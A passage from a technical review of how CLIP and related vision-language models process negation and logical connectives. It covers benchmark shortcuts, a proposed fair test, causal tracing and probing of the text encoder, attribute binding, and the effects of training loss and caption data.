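The way the options relate to each other may also give a clue to the answer. In the published example with a person and no fork, all three wrong options (a fork with no person, a fork, and no person) could be true of the same picture, and only the correct option contradicts the others. The published examples from VOC2007 and the videos have the same pattern. If this pattern is common, a language model could answer many questions by picking the option that contradicts the rest.

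CLIP can't use this clue, because it scores each caption separately. A generative model that receives all four options together could use it, which would exaggerate its advantage over CLIP. A text-only baseline for NegBench should therefore include a language model that receives all the options together.

The synthetic images avoid this pattern, since their four options cover every combination of the two objects. But the images show either both objects or A alone, so "only B" and "neither" are never correct. A model that learned never to pick those two could reach 50% by guessing between the others.

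### Small objects and near-ties in VALSE

On VALSE's existence task, Udandarao and colleagues found that LLaMA reaches 62.0% without the images, almost the same as GPT-1.

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, found that CLIP also does better when the named object is large. They measured object size with an image segmentation model and dropped the 43% of cases in which the object filled less than a tenth of the image. Accuracy on the remaining cases reached 85%. Some of CLIP's errors on VALSE may therefore come from poor object recognition rather than a failure to understand "no".

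However, an object's size can be measured only when the object is in the picture, and the affirmative caption is always correct for those pictures. A model that always chose the affirmative caption would score 100% on them, so the 85% is weak evidence about negation. Size also has a correlation of only 0.32 with CLIP's margin, so it accounts for about 10% of the variance. Quantmeyer and colleagues call for more analysis before concluding that the benchmark is invalid.

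Many of CLIP's answers also depend on small differences in score. In 295 of the 490 pairs that Quantmeyer and colleagues analysed, the two captions' scores differ by no more than one point on CLIP's scale, or about 0.01 in cosine similarity. A slight bias toward one wording could change many of these answers.

### Foils written by language models

LogicBench's main weakness is that, outside its medical part, people wrote the correct captions and five language models wrote the foils. The same models also wrote the foils used to train LogicCLIP, which make up three quarters of its 475,624 training captions. LogicCLIP could therefore learn to reject captions written in a language model's style without learning any logic.

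An experiment in the appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper suggests that this risk is serious. LogicCLIP's training combines the usual contrastive loss, a multiple-choice loss that trains the model to score the correct caption above its foils, and a classifier loss that teaches the text encoder to identify the kind of logic in a caption. They also trained versions with only one of these losses. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in the four domains and recall@1 on ordinary COCO captions, all in per cent.

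| Training | Everyday images | Videos | Traffic accidents | Medicine | COCO recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP ViT-B/32) | 38.6 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Multiple-choice loss only | 91.3 | 94.4 | 83.8 | 20.8 | 0.16 |
| Classifier loss only | 71.0 | 70.4 | 74.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Contrastive loss only | 60.2 | 52.2 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 35.8 |
| All three (LogicCLIP) | 81.9 | 77.9 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 42.5 |

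The model trained with only the multiple-choice loss has lost almost all ability to match captions with images. Yet it answers 91.3% of the questions about everyday images correctly, close to the human score of 96.3%. The model trained with the classifier loss, which doesn't involve images, picks the right COCO image out of 5,000 about as often as random guessing would, but still answers 71.0% of the questions correctly. The most likely explanation is that the captions' wording is enough to answer most of these questions.

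The medical questions support this explanation. Language models wrote both the correct captions and the foils for these questions, and the model trained with only the multiple-choice loss falls to 20.8%, close to the 20% expected by chance. This isn't conclusive, because radiology reports also differ from the everyday captions used in training.

Poor retrieval doesn't completely rule out that these models use the image when they choose between captions. Replacing each image with an unrelated one, as Pokhrel and colleagues did for NegBench, would test this directly. If accuracy stayed near 91%, the image would be irrelevant. The same language models could also paraphrase the correct captions, so that style no longer distinguishes the correct captions from the foils. To test for familiarity with particular writers, the test foils could come from people or from a language model that wrote none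 of the training foils.

NegBench is less prone to this problem because LLaMA 3.1 paraphrases both its correct and wrong captions. But LLaMA 3.1 also wrote the negated captions that Alhamoud and colleagues used for fine-tuning, so their models may benefit from familiar phrasing.

Checking samples by hand can find wrong answers, but captions that are all correct can still have a style that gives the answer away. *NegVQA* (2025) used GPT-4o to negate questions about images, and a manual check found 97 of 100 correct. At that rate, about 220 of its 7,379 questions would be faulty. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checks its negated questions for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation.

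### A fair test of a connective

A fair test could start with two objects that the model recognises reliably on their own, such as a dog and a bicycle. It needs photographs of both, of each alone and of neither, all from the same kind of source and with the objects clearly visible. The captions would be:

- "a dog and a bicycle"
- "a dog or a bicycle, or both"
- "a dog but no bicycle"
- "a bicycle but no dog"
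- "neither a dog nor a bicycle"

All five captions name the same objects, and each is correct for some photographs and wrong for others. The test should compare different photographs for each caption and different captions for each photograph, and report results separately for each connective. Additive scoring would choose the wrong photograph every time for the "neither" caption.

The "or" caption needs extra care, because it is true of three of the four kinds of photograph. A text-only model could gain points by always preferring it. To cancel such preferences, the test can compare two captions, $c$ and $c'$, across two photographs, $I$ and $J$:

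$$\Delta = [s(I,c)-s(I,c')]-[s(J,c)-s(J,c')].$$

Let $c$ be the "or" caption, $c'$ the "and" caption, $I$ a photograph of a dog alone and $J$ one of a dog and a bicycle. The "or" caption is true of both photographs, but the "and" caption is true only of $J$, so $\Delta$ should be positive. A fixed preference for either caption cancels out, and a model that only adds up concepts gets $\Delta = 0$.

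A positive $\Delta$ shows that the connective has an effect in the right direction, but the effect may be too small to change the ranking, like the combined shift of 0.025 that Alshehri and colleagues measured for "not". The test should therefore report both $\Delta$ and the rankings.

Each connective should appear in several wordings, including some that were absent from the fine-tuning data, such as "lacks" or "free of" for negation. The same writer should produce all the captions. Text-only baselines should include one model that scores each caption separately and one that is given all the options together.

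The table shows how far existing tests meet these conditions.

| Test | Same content words in the captions compared | Truth-table cases | Direction of comparison | Text-only check | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALSE existence | yes | both cases for "not" | captions | yes | mostly one sentence pattern |
| NegBench, COCO questions | no | one object present, one absent | captions | unrelated photographs | templates and paraphrases |
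| NegBench, synthetic images | yes | two of four | both | none in the original paper | templates and paraphrases |
| LogicBench | not always | not controlled | both | none in the original paper | foils from the writers of LogicCLIP's training foils |
| SugarCrepe | only in swaps | no test of "or" or "not" | captions | yes, but models pass it | human captions, ChatGPT foils |
| N-COCO | one caption at a time | valid and violating images | images | not needed | ten short queries |

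MedNeg-Bench, a medical test in *NAST* (2026), also nearly meets the requirements for content words and truth-table cases. Its four answer options mark the same three findings as present or absent in different combinations, so they cover four of the eight possible cases.

None of these tests meets every condition. The synthetic part of NegBench would be the easiest to extend to meet them all, because it already has captions for all four cases and lacks only images with B alone, images with neither object, an "or" caption, and a text-only baseline.

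## Where the information is lost

A benchmark can show that "no" has the wrong effect on a score, but not where the information is lost. The text encoder might discard the word, or the final embedding might still reflect it in a form that has little influence on the dot product with an image. The second problem may be fixable without retraining the encoder.

### Following "no" through the text encoder

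CLIP's text encoder splits a caption into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds an end marker, and passes a list of numbers for each token through 12 layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The caption's embedding comes from the end marker alone, so "no" can affect the score only if its effect reaches that position.

Quantmeyer and colleagues followed it there with causal tracing, a method from research on language models. They took sentence pairs from VALSE such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", adding "some" where needed to make the lengths match. They ran the affirmative sentence through the encoder, but at one layer $l$ and one position $p$ they replaced the encoder's numbers with those from the negated sentence. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the scores of the affirmative and negated sentences for the same photograph,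 and $s^*_{l,p}$ the score after the replacement. The causal tracing effect is

$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{s_+-s^*_{l,p}}{s_+-s_-}.$$

A value of 1 means the replacement changes the score as much as negating the sentence does, and 0 means it doesn't change the score.

The method determines the results at both ends of the path, so only the route between them is informative. Before the first layer, the sentences differ only in "no", so replacing that token must give 1. After the last layer, replacing the end marker must also give 1, because the embedding comes from that position.

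In the first three layers, almost all of the effect is at "no". At layer 4 it drops sharply there and appears at the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker. The effect is split between these two through layer 7, where no single position restores more than 60%. From layer 8 onwards, most of the effect is at the end marker.

Measurements of the attention heads are consistent with this route. Quantmeyer and colleagues measured how much more each head attends to "no" than to the word in its place in the affirmative sentence. Only 8% of heads show a difference above 0.1, most of them in early layers. The most selective head, in layer 4, passes information from "no" to the full stop. The pattern was similar in 554 other sentences containing "no", but the most selective head was in layer 2.

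So the text encoder doesn't simply drop the word. But the tracing covers only the 153 of 490 pairs that CLIP gets right by a clear margin, because the formula divides by the difference between the two scores, and the result means little when that difference is close to zero. The tracing can't show what goes wrong in the other pairs. The attention patterns don't explain the errors either, since they look the same for right and wrong answers, and no selective head's attention correlates above 0.2 with CLIP's margin.

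The noun's position also has an effect, which lasts into the middle layers, but only when the negated sentence is the true one. Quantmeyer and colleagues speculate that confirming an absence requires searching the whole image. But the text encoder has no access to the image, so the difference must come either from the sentences in the two groups or from the same change in the text having different effects with different images.

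Sammani and colleagues tested whether the end marker contains information about negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a probe, a linear classifier that takes the marker's internal values as input, at each layer to tell the negated captions from the originals. For three sizes of CLIP, accuracy on new captions is at least 99% at layer 4, the same layer where the effect arrives in causal tracing. Accuracy is higher in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

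The probe's task is easy, though, because it only has to detect that a caption contains a negation, so "a dog but no bicycle" and "a bicycle but no dog" get the same label. Writing style may also help the probe, as in LogicBench, since people wrote the original captions and a language model rewrote the others.

Fine-tuning experiments also point to the early layers. Xu trained different parts of CLIP's text encoder on negated captions and got much higher accuracy by training the early layers than by training the later ones. Xu attributes this to the early layers being better at the fine syntax needed to find what "no" applies to. But the result doesn't show that the problem is in the early layers. A change there can affect every later layer, so training them may help more even if the problem is elsewhere.

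Switching heads off is a more direct way to find the responsible ones. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this for each of the 96 heads in the text encoder of a chest X-ray model and measures how much a negated prompt's score changes. Switching off a head that carries information about the disease would also change that score, so the change should be compared with the effect of switching off the same head for the affirmative prompt.

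### Plots of the finished embeddings

Alhamoud and colleagues looked at the encoder's final output. For each object, they wrote 24 affirmative captions, such as "This image includes A", and 24 negated ones, such as "This image lacks A". They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the 48 embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most.

The four models they compare differ clearly:

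| Model | Affirmative and negated captions | Negated captions for different objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | overlap | no clear separation by polarity |
| NegCLIP | overlap | no clear separation by polarity |
| CoN-CLIP | separate | collapse towards one point |
| Sentence Transformer (text only) | separate | separate |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude from the overlap in their PCA plot that CLIP and NegCLIP don't distinguish positive from negative statements. The plot shows only the two directions with the most variance, so it can leave out a difference that a probe finds easily. This could explain why their conclusion seems to contradict the probe result. When two equally large groups have averages a distance $\delta$ apart, the separation adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance. The shifts from "not" that Alshehri and colleagues measured have an average length of 0.31 and an average cosine of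 0.62 between objects. The part they share therefore has a length of about $0.31\sqrt{0.62}\approx0.24$ and adds about 0.015. Two nouns whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart and add 0.10, nearly seven times as much. The 24 different wordings add variance too, so negation may not be among the top two directions.

*Not Just What's There* (2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion from a similar plot. Its plot of CLIP embeddings also places "there is a woman" close to its negation, with different pairs far apart, but the paper takes this as a sign that the two meanings could be separated. Neither plot shows whether they can be, because points that are close in two dimensions may be far apart in a third.

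CoN-CLIP's collapse is a more serious loss. If "no dog" and "no bicycle" have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score for any image, and no later step that uses only the embedding can reliably recover the noun.

The Sentence Transformer, which compares sentences and has no image encoder, shows that one vector can represent both an object and whether it is negated. It places "flowers but not cats" along the line between "flowers" and "not cats". This is still additive, but one of the parts is "not cats" rather than "cats". Because the model never has to match its vectors to photographs, its success doesn't show that a shared space for text and images can do the same.

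NegCLIP separates captions of the form "A but not B" better than CLIP does, yet it does badly on multiple-choice questions whose answers have that form. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that its text encoder may represent these captions adequately but in a way that doesn't line up with the image encoder.

### Present in the embedding, absent from the ranking

A probe can succeed where the match score fails because the two use the embedding differently. A linear probe computes $w\cdot t$, where $t$ is the caption's embedding and training chooses $w$ to bring out one piece of information. In the match score $v_I\cdot t$, the image fixes the other vector. If negation moves the caption by an amount $\delta$ in the direction $w$, the gap between the scores of images $I$ and $J$ changes by

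$$\delta\, w\cdot(v_I-v_J).$$

If $w$ is at right angles to the differences between image embeddings, this is zero for every pair. The probe could then detect negation perfectly even if negation had no effect on the ranking of images. At most, negation would raise or lower every image's score by the same amount, which is a fixed preference for or against negated captions.

A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it, or even that the information was useful in training. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a more complex classifier might succeed.

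Alshehri and colleagues measured how much of the information reaches the ranking in CLIP ViT-B/32. The image side is in fairly good order. With the query "a X", an image that contains the object outscores one that doesn't 88% of the time. With "no X", the ranking should reverse, but the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94, and images without the object come out ahead in only 12% of comparisons. Changing "and" to "or" also leaves a correlation of about 0.94, much the same as trivial rewording. (For these two words, similar rankings aren't necessarily wrong.)

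They then ranked images by the residual, the part of a caption's embedding at right angles to the embeddings of its nouns. For "no X", the residual alone puts an image without the object first in 68% of comparisons. With the whole caption, accuracy rises from 12% to about 66% as they multiply the residual by larger factors before computing the score. So the encoder does represent something useful about the negation, but the noun's contribution outweighs it in the score.

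But 68% is modest, since reversing the ranking for "a X" would give 88%. Most of what an image search needs is therefore missing from the residual or is in directions that don't match the images. The negation residual does better than about 80% of random directions at right angles to the noun, which is a weak result for any single object.

For "neither A nor B", the residual is right in only 17% of comparisons, far below chance. It tends to rise when the objects are present, so amplifying it does not help. Subtracting it would give 83%, but a system would need a rule from outside the score for when to subtract.

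Alshehri and colleagues also describe the residuals for "and" and "or" as correctly aligned, because they rank images better than chance. This alone does not show that the encoder distinguishes the two words. A residual that only rose with the number of named objects in an image would pass both tests and fail the one for "neither", as observed. A better test would subtract the "or" embedding from the "and" embedding and check whether the difference favors images with both objects over images with one.

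### Colours and shapes

The clearest evidence that information is present but unused comes from attribute binding. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh trained probes on the image and text embeddings separately, with one probe for each kind of object. Given an embedding for "blue cylinder and red cube", the cube probe has to predict "red".

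The researchers used three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR has simple shapes in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has animals. Those on the left are always blue or grass-textured and those on the right are always red or stone-textured, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. To remove this shortcut, they built PUG:SPARE, which has eight colours in varying positions. The test scenes pair coloured objects that never occur together in training.

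The table gives test accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-L/14. The two right-hand columns show how often the correct caption outscores the same caption with the colours or textures swapped, where chance is 50%.

| Scenes | Probe on image | Probe on text | CLIP's match score | Match score with one linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

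A linear classifier can nearly always recover the binding (which attribute belongs to which object) from either the image embedding or the text embedding alone, but the similarity score between the two embeddings identifies the correct binding at close to chance. As scenes gain more objects, the classifier's accuracy stays above 80% on text embeddings but falls from about 90% to about 60% on image embeddings.

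The published chance level for the CLEVR probes is 12%, which is too low a baseline for testing binding. A classifier that knew which two colours were in the scene and guessed which belonged to the cube would be right about 56% of the time (both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight). As a stronger control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained fresh encoders only to list the colours present, without assigning them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP scores well above both, but the control's text embeddings still contain a good deal of binding information that their training didn't require. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a model's training required the information the probe finds.

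The visual search experiment tests the image encoder in another way. The picture is full of green spheres and red cubes, and the question is whether it also contains a red sphere. Neither redness nor roundness gives the answer, only their combination in one object. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings exceeds 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, both for these shapes and for a version with coloured letters. Comparing the image with captions that do or don't mention a red sphere gives chance accuracy. (A representation that counted colours and shapes exactly could also solve the task, since red things would outnumber cubes, but at 35 objects that would take very precise counting.)

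If both embeddings contain the binding, the mismatch between them might be simple. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix $A$, changing the score to $v_I\cdot At$. This linear map, shown in the table, recovers almost all of the missing performance. It is needed because the two encoders represent the same binding in mostly different directions. The weights of the image and text probes have cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20 before the map is applied, and 0.65 to 0.78 afterwards.

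The map also helps with real photographs, but it is less clear why. The next table compares the results, in per cent, of maps for CLIP ViT-B/32 trained with and without swapped captions as wrong answers.

| Version | ARO relation | ARO attribute | ARO COCO order | SugarCrepe swap | COCO recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 48 | 62 | 30 |
| Map, without swapped captions | 59 | 64 | 32 | 69 | 41 |
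| Map, with swapped captions | 82 | 69 | 81 | 74 | 41 |
| NegCLIP | 81 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 41 |

(The 63% for CLIP on relations is higher than the 59% in ARO's own tables.)

On ARO, nearly all of the gain depends on training with swapped captions, many of which sound odd. The map can learn to give odd captions low scores whatever the image shows, because every score contains the term $\bar v\cdot At$, where $\bar v$ is the average image embedding. The artificial scenes are better evidence, because "red cube and blue sphere" sounds no more natural than "blue cube and red sphere". On CLEVR, the map for ViT-L/14 reaches 95% even without swapped captions in training.

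### Why another study found no binding

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) reached a much more negative conclusion with very similar scenes. Choosing among five labels, CLIP identified a single coloured shape 92% of the time on the main test set. With two objects in the scene, its accuracy was 31%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87% on the training scenes, but on the test scenes it fell to 0.25%.

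The 31% is close to what additive scoring predicts. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, the correct label is "red cube", and the wrong options are "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random labels. "Red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube" each name a colour and a shape that are present, so an additive scorer would rate them equally and be right a third of the time. CLIP's mistakes also fit this prediction, since only 1.5% of them get both the colour and the shape of the target object wrong.

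This result is about the match score, so it is compatible with the successful probes. Koishigarina and colleagues also object to testing a two-object scene with a one-object label, because "yellow cube" combines attributes of both objects and may match the scene as a whole quite well. They prefer full captions with the colours swapped.

The fine-tuning result is harder to reconcile. Lewis and colleagues kept some colour-shape pairs out of training, so the model never trained on a red cube. Koishigarina and colleagues kept out only combinations of two coloured objects, so red cubes did appear in training, beside other objects. Their linear map reached 1.29% when they trained it on the stricter data, and 94.3% after they reshuffled the same kind of data so that every coloured shape occurred in training.

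So the map doesn't recover a general rule for attaching colours to shapes. CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, and the map may learn to match each one separately. That is still evidence of binding, because the embeddings must distinguish a scene with a red cube from one with a red sphere and a yellow cube. But matching familiar combinations is a much weaker ability than understanding a new one from its parts.

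Other researchers attribute the problem to the text encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues cite *Text Encoders Bottleneck Compositionality in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), among work showing that CLIP's text encoder handles negation and spatial and numerical reasoning poorly. The near-perfect text probes rule out such a bottleneck only for colours in short, regular captions.

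### Does the binding result carry over to negation?

Koishigarina and colleagues explicitly leave negation out of their study, and one linear map may not repair it as easily. A red cube in a caption corresponds to a red cube in the image, so the map only has to align two representations of the same thing. Nothing in an image corresponds to "no bicycle" in this way, so the map must give that caption a low score wherever the image encoder represents a bicycle, while still giving "a bicycle" a high score there.

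Suppose that "no" added exactly the same vector $n$ to every noun's embedding, so that "no dog" became $t_{\text{dog}}+n$. A linear probe could then detect negation perfectly. But take a photograph $I$ of a dog alone and a photograph $J$ of a bicycle alone, and write $g(I,\text{dog})=v_I\cdot At_{\text{dog}}$ and $c(I)=v_I\cdot An$. "No dog" should rank $J$ first and "no bicycle" should rank $I$ first:

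$$g(J,\text{dog})+c(J) > g(I,\text{dog})+c(I),$$
$$g(I,\text{bicycle})+c(I) > g(J,\text{bicycle})+c(J).$$

Adding the two lines cancels $c$ and leaves

$$g(J,\text{dog})+g(I,\text{bicycle}) > g(I,\text{dog})+g(J,\text{bicycle}).$$

The captions "a dog" and "a bicycle" require the opposite, since the dog photograph should score higher for the first and the bicycle photograph for the second. No matrix $A$ can satisfy all four captions, however much data it is trained on.

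In the real CLIP, the vector that "no" adds (the negation residual) is partly shared across nouns and partly specific to each one, and only the specific part can help rank images. Alshehri and colleagues tested this directly and found that the residuals of different objects are alike, with an average cosine of 0.65. Ranking images by each object's own residual is right in 65% of comparisons. When they shuffle the residuals, so that "no cat" gets the one from "no dog", accuracy falls to 51%. The shared part is enough for a probe to detect negation, but it barely helps with the ranking.

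It is not yet known whether a linear map could make better use of the noun-specific part. A first step would be to train a probe to name the denied object in captions such as "a dog but no bicycle", using both orders of the nouns and several wordings. If the probe succeeded, the next step would be to train a map on affirmative and negated captions together and test it on objects that were never negated in training. The failure on unseen coloured shapes suggests that generalising to those objects would be the hardest part.

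## What the training objective and the training data contribute

CLIP's text encoder keeps some information about negation, but this information barely affects the match score. Researchers usually give two explanations: the contrastive loss, which a model can make very small just by recognising objects, and the training data, whose captions rarely mention what is absent. Zhou and colleagues blame both. Training experiments can help separate the two by changing the captions while keeping the loss fixed, or the reverse.

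### What lowers the contrastive loss

Suppose a training batch has only four image-caption pairs, and one pairs a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog but no bicycle". The table gives illustrative cosine similarities between this photograph and the four captions. The right-hand column gives each caption's share of the softmax at a temperature of 0.01, which matches the factor of 100 in CLIP's scores.

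| Caption | Cosine with the dog photograph | Share of the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog but no bicycle" | 0.24 | 99.986% |
| "a red bus in the snow" | 0.14 | 0.005% |
| "two boats in a harbour" | 0.14 | 0.005% |
| "a bowl of soup" | 0.14 | 0.005% |

The photograph's loss, the negative logarithm of the top share, is about 0.00014. Recognising the dog was enough to get it that low. If the model also learned to use "no", and this raised the correct caption's score by 0.025, the size of the combined shift that Alshehri and colleagues measured, the loss would fall by only about 0.0001.

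If "a dog and a bicycle" replaces the bus caption, additive scoring gives both dog captions 0.24 and about half of the softmax each, so the loss is 0.69. Raising the correct caption's score by 0.025 lowers the loss to 0.08. Learning "no" therefore reduces the loss about 5,000 times as much when the batch contains a caption with the same objects and a different connective.

Sammani and colleagues make this shortcut argument when they write that a bag-of-words strategy can be enough for a low loss. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) tested the general tendency to learn shortcuts by planting artificial clues in the training data. Contrastive models came to rely on these clues, and did so more when the clues carried more information. Object names are similar clues that occur naturally.

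But the loss doesn't make connectives impossible to learn. CLIP's real batches had 32,768 pairs, so many of them must have contained several dogs and bicycles. A photograph of a dog with a bicycle competes for the caption "a dog but no bicycle", whatever its own caption is. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{s(I,c)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(I,c)}{p(I)\,p(c)} + \text{constant},$$

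where $p(I,c)$ is the probability that the image and the caption occur together. If people write "a dog but no bicycle" only for photographs without a bicycle, this ideal score is very low for photographs with one. So the unchanged loss can teach a model to use "no", provided that enough captions use the word to describe the picture.

The ideal score reflects how people use a caption, which can differ from whether the caption is true. "A dog or a bicycle" is true of a photograph of a dog, but hardly anyone would caption the photograph that way. A model would therefore learn little about the truth table of "or" from more data of the same kind.

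### How often captions mention what is absent

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 2.91 million of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, or 0.70%. LAION-400M is a public collection of web captions that other groups have used to train CLIP models. OpenAI has not released the training data for the original CLIP, so this rate is only an indirect estimate for that model. At that rate, one of its training batches would contain about 230 captions with a negation word.

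Negation is similarly rare in captions that people write for research datasets. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott, 2016) found it in 0.56% of the captions in Flickr30K and 0.54% of those in COCO, including verbs such as "lack" and "miss". The low rate is unsurprising, because the writers were instructed to describe only what they could see.

A model would learn little about absence from many of these captions. Park and colleagues give examples from LAION-400M such as "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings", where the negation is unrelated to what the picture shows. They don't report how common such cases are.

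Van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted by hand the 892 different Flickr30K captions that their search found. Of these, 488 say that something is absent from the scene, but 282 captions are about people without shirts and another 59 are about people without shoes. A bare chest is visible, so a model could learn "without a shirt" as a name for bare chests and learn nothing about "without" in front of other nouns. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expect this skew to make other negations harder to learn.

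The rarity of negated captions can't fully explain the failures with "not". LAION-400M contains almost 3 million of them, yet Park and colleagues improved CLIP's handling of negation with only 229,000 new ones. The number of negated captions seems to matter less than what they deny and whether the denial helps to identify the image. Rarity also doesn't explain the failures with "and", which is the most common of the nine relations in LogicBench.

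### Changing the captions but not the loss

The fine-tuning experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues is the clearest test of the data explanation. They started with CC12M, a collection of about 10 million web images with captions. LLaMA 3.1 listed the objects in each caption and suggested related objects that might be absent, and an object detector checked both lists against the image. LLaMA then wrote three new captions per image that correctly described an object as absent.

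They fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions and, separately, on the new ones, using the ordinary contrastive loss each time. In a further version, they added a multiple-choice loss, with one correct caption and three incorrect ones for each image. The table shows results on COCO, in per cent, with CLIP and NegCLIP as starting points.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning | Recall@5 | Recall@5 with a denial | Multiple choice |
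|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP | negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP | negated captions and multiple-choice loss | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | none | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP | ordinary captions | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
| NegCLIP | negated captions | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
| NegCLIP | negated captions and multiple-choice loss | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

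Alhamoud and colleagues report that training on negated captions improves CLIP by 8.1 points over the original model. The gain is 12.6 points (11.5 for NegCLIP) over training on ordinary captions for the same images, which is the fairer comparison. Both kinds of training used the same loss function, so better captions clearly help, but CLIP still gets more than half of the questions wrong after this training.

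Adding the multiple-choice loss gives CLIP another 7.1 points and NegCLIP another 15.8. This step also adds new captions, the foils, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. To separate the two effects, one could add the same foils to the ordinary contrastive loss as extra wrong captions.

For CLIP, the multiple-choice loss also lowers recall on negated captions from 57.8% to 51.9%, and on the video test from 53.5% to 43.9%. NegCLIP's recall on COCO barely drops, so the size of the drop depends on the starting model.

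Alhamoud and colleagues also varied the weight $\alpha$ in the combined loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{contrastive}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{multiple choice}}.$$

| Weight $\alpha$ of the contrastive loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 59.4 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 47.3 |

Giving the multiple-choice loss a weight of 1% raises accuracy by 7.1 points, and increasing the weight to 50% adds nothing more. Accuracy rises further only when the contrastive loss is removed, and then only to 59.4%, even though the model trained on questions in the same format.

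The result on LogicBench is less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues tested the model that Alhamoud and colleagues trained with both losses. It scored 44.1% on "not", only three points above the original CLIP, but gained 26 points on "and", which the training didn't target. Much of what it learned may therefore be a general ability to reject foils, with little specific to negation.

### Changing the loss but not the data

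Radiology provides the opposite test, because its reports often state that a disease is absent. *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested three chest X-ray models with the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that an image the prompt correctly describes scores higher than one it doesn't. Chance is 0.5. The right-hand column shows 1 minus the AUC for the affirmative prompt, which is what the AUC for the negated prompt would be if "no" had no effect on the scores.

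| Model | Affirmative prompt | Negated prompt | Negated prompt if "no" had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 |

MedKLIP and KAD behave almost as if the negating word weren't there, and CARZero still scores below chance. Training on medical reports, which are full of negated statements, was evidently not enough to teach these models negation. However, they differ from CLIP in more than their data. For example, MedKLIP's method breaks reports down into separate facts before training.

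Kim and Lee then fine-tuned CARZero on one set of labelled X-rays with different losses. A contrastive loss with only affirmative prompts improved the affirmative results and made the negated ones worse. Including negated prompts helped, but a gap remained between affirmative and negated results. A multiple-choice loss, which trains the model to choose a text for an image and an image for a text, gave 0.851 for affirmative prompts and 0.836 for negated ones. Across datasets, the gap was on average 0.12 smaller than with contrastive fine-tuning.

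The proposed explanation for the difference is the large number of healthy patients. "There is no pneumonia" is true of most X-rays in a batch, so the model learns very little from matching it with one of them. The multiple-choice loss instead makes the model choose between conflicting statements.

This is good evidence that the loss matters, because the contrastive versions used the same X-rays, and one of them also had the same architecture. The result may not carry over to CLIP, because CARZero has cross-attention, which lets it compare an image with the individual words of a prompt, whereas CLIP compares them with a single dot product.

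### How far the gains carry over

Several other groups have fine-tuned CLIP to handle negation or other logical wording. The next table compares each model's accuracy on a test similar to its training with its accuracy on a less similar test. All scores are percentages for ViT-B/32, with the original CLIP's score first. Omni-NegCLIP is the model that Xu trained on both true and false denials.

| Model | What changed in training | Test close to the training | Test further away |
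|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | swapped captions as wrong answers | ARO relations: 59 → 81 | NegBench questions: 39.2 → 28.6 |
| CoN-CLIP | false negated captions as wrong answers, plus extra images | CC-Neg: 65.7 → 99.7 | NegRefCOCOg: 57.7 → 55.2 |
| NegationCLIP | true negated captions, same loss | VALSE existence: 71.0 → 80.2 | CC-Neg: 65.7 → 66.2 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | both kinds of negated caption, separate losses | CC-Neg: 65.7 → 99.6; NegRefCOCOg: 57.7 → 64.6 | none |
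| LogicCLIP | logical foils, three losses | LogicBench, everyday images: 38.6 → 81.9 | LogicBench, medicine: 16.5 → 33.8 |
| CS-CLIP | foils for separate parts of captions | half-truths, Qwen foils: 34.0 → 76.4 | half-truths, Mistral foils: 28.6 → 67.2 |

NegCLIP shows that learning about word order doesn't help with negation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it on captions with swapped words, which contain the same function words as the originals, so "no" never helped the model identify the wrong caption.

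### False denials and true denials

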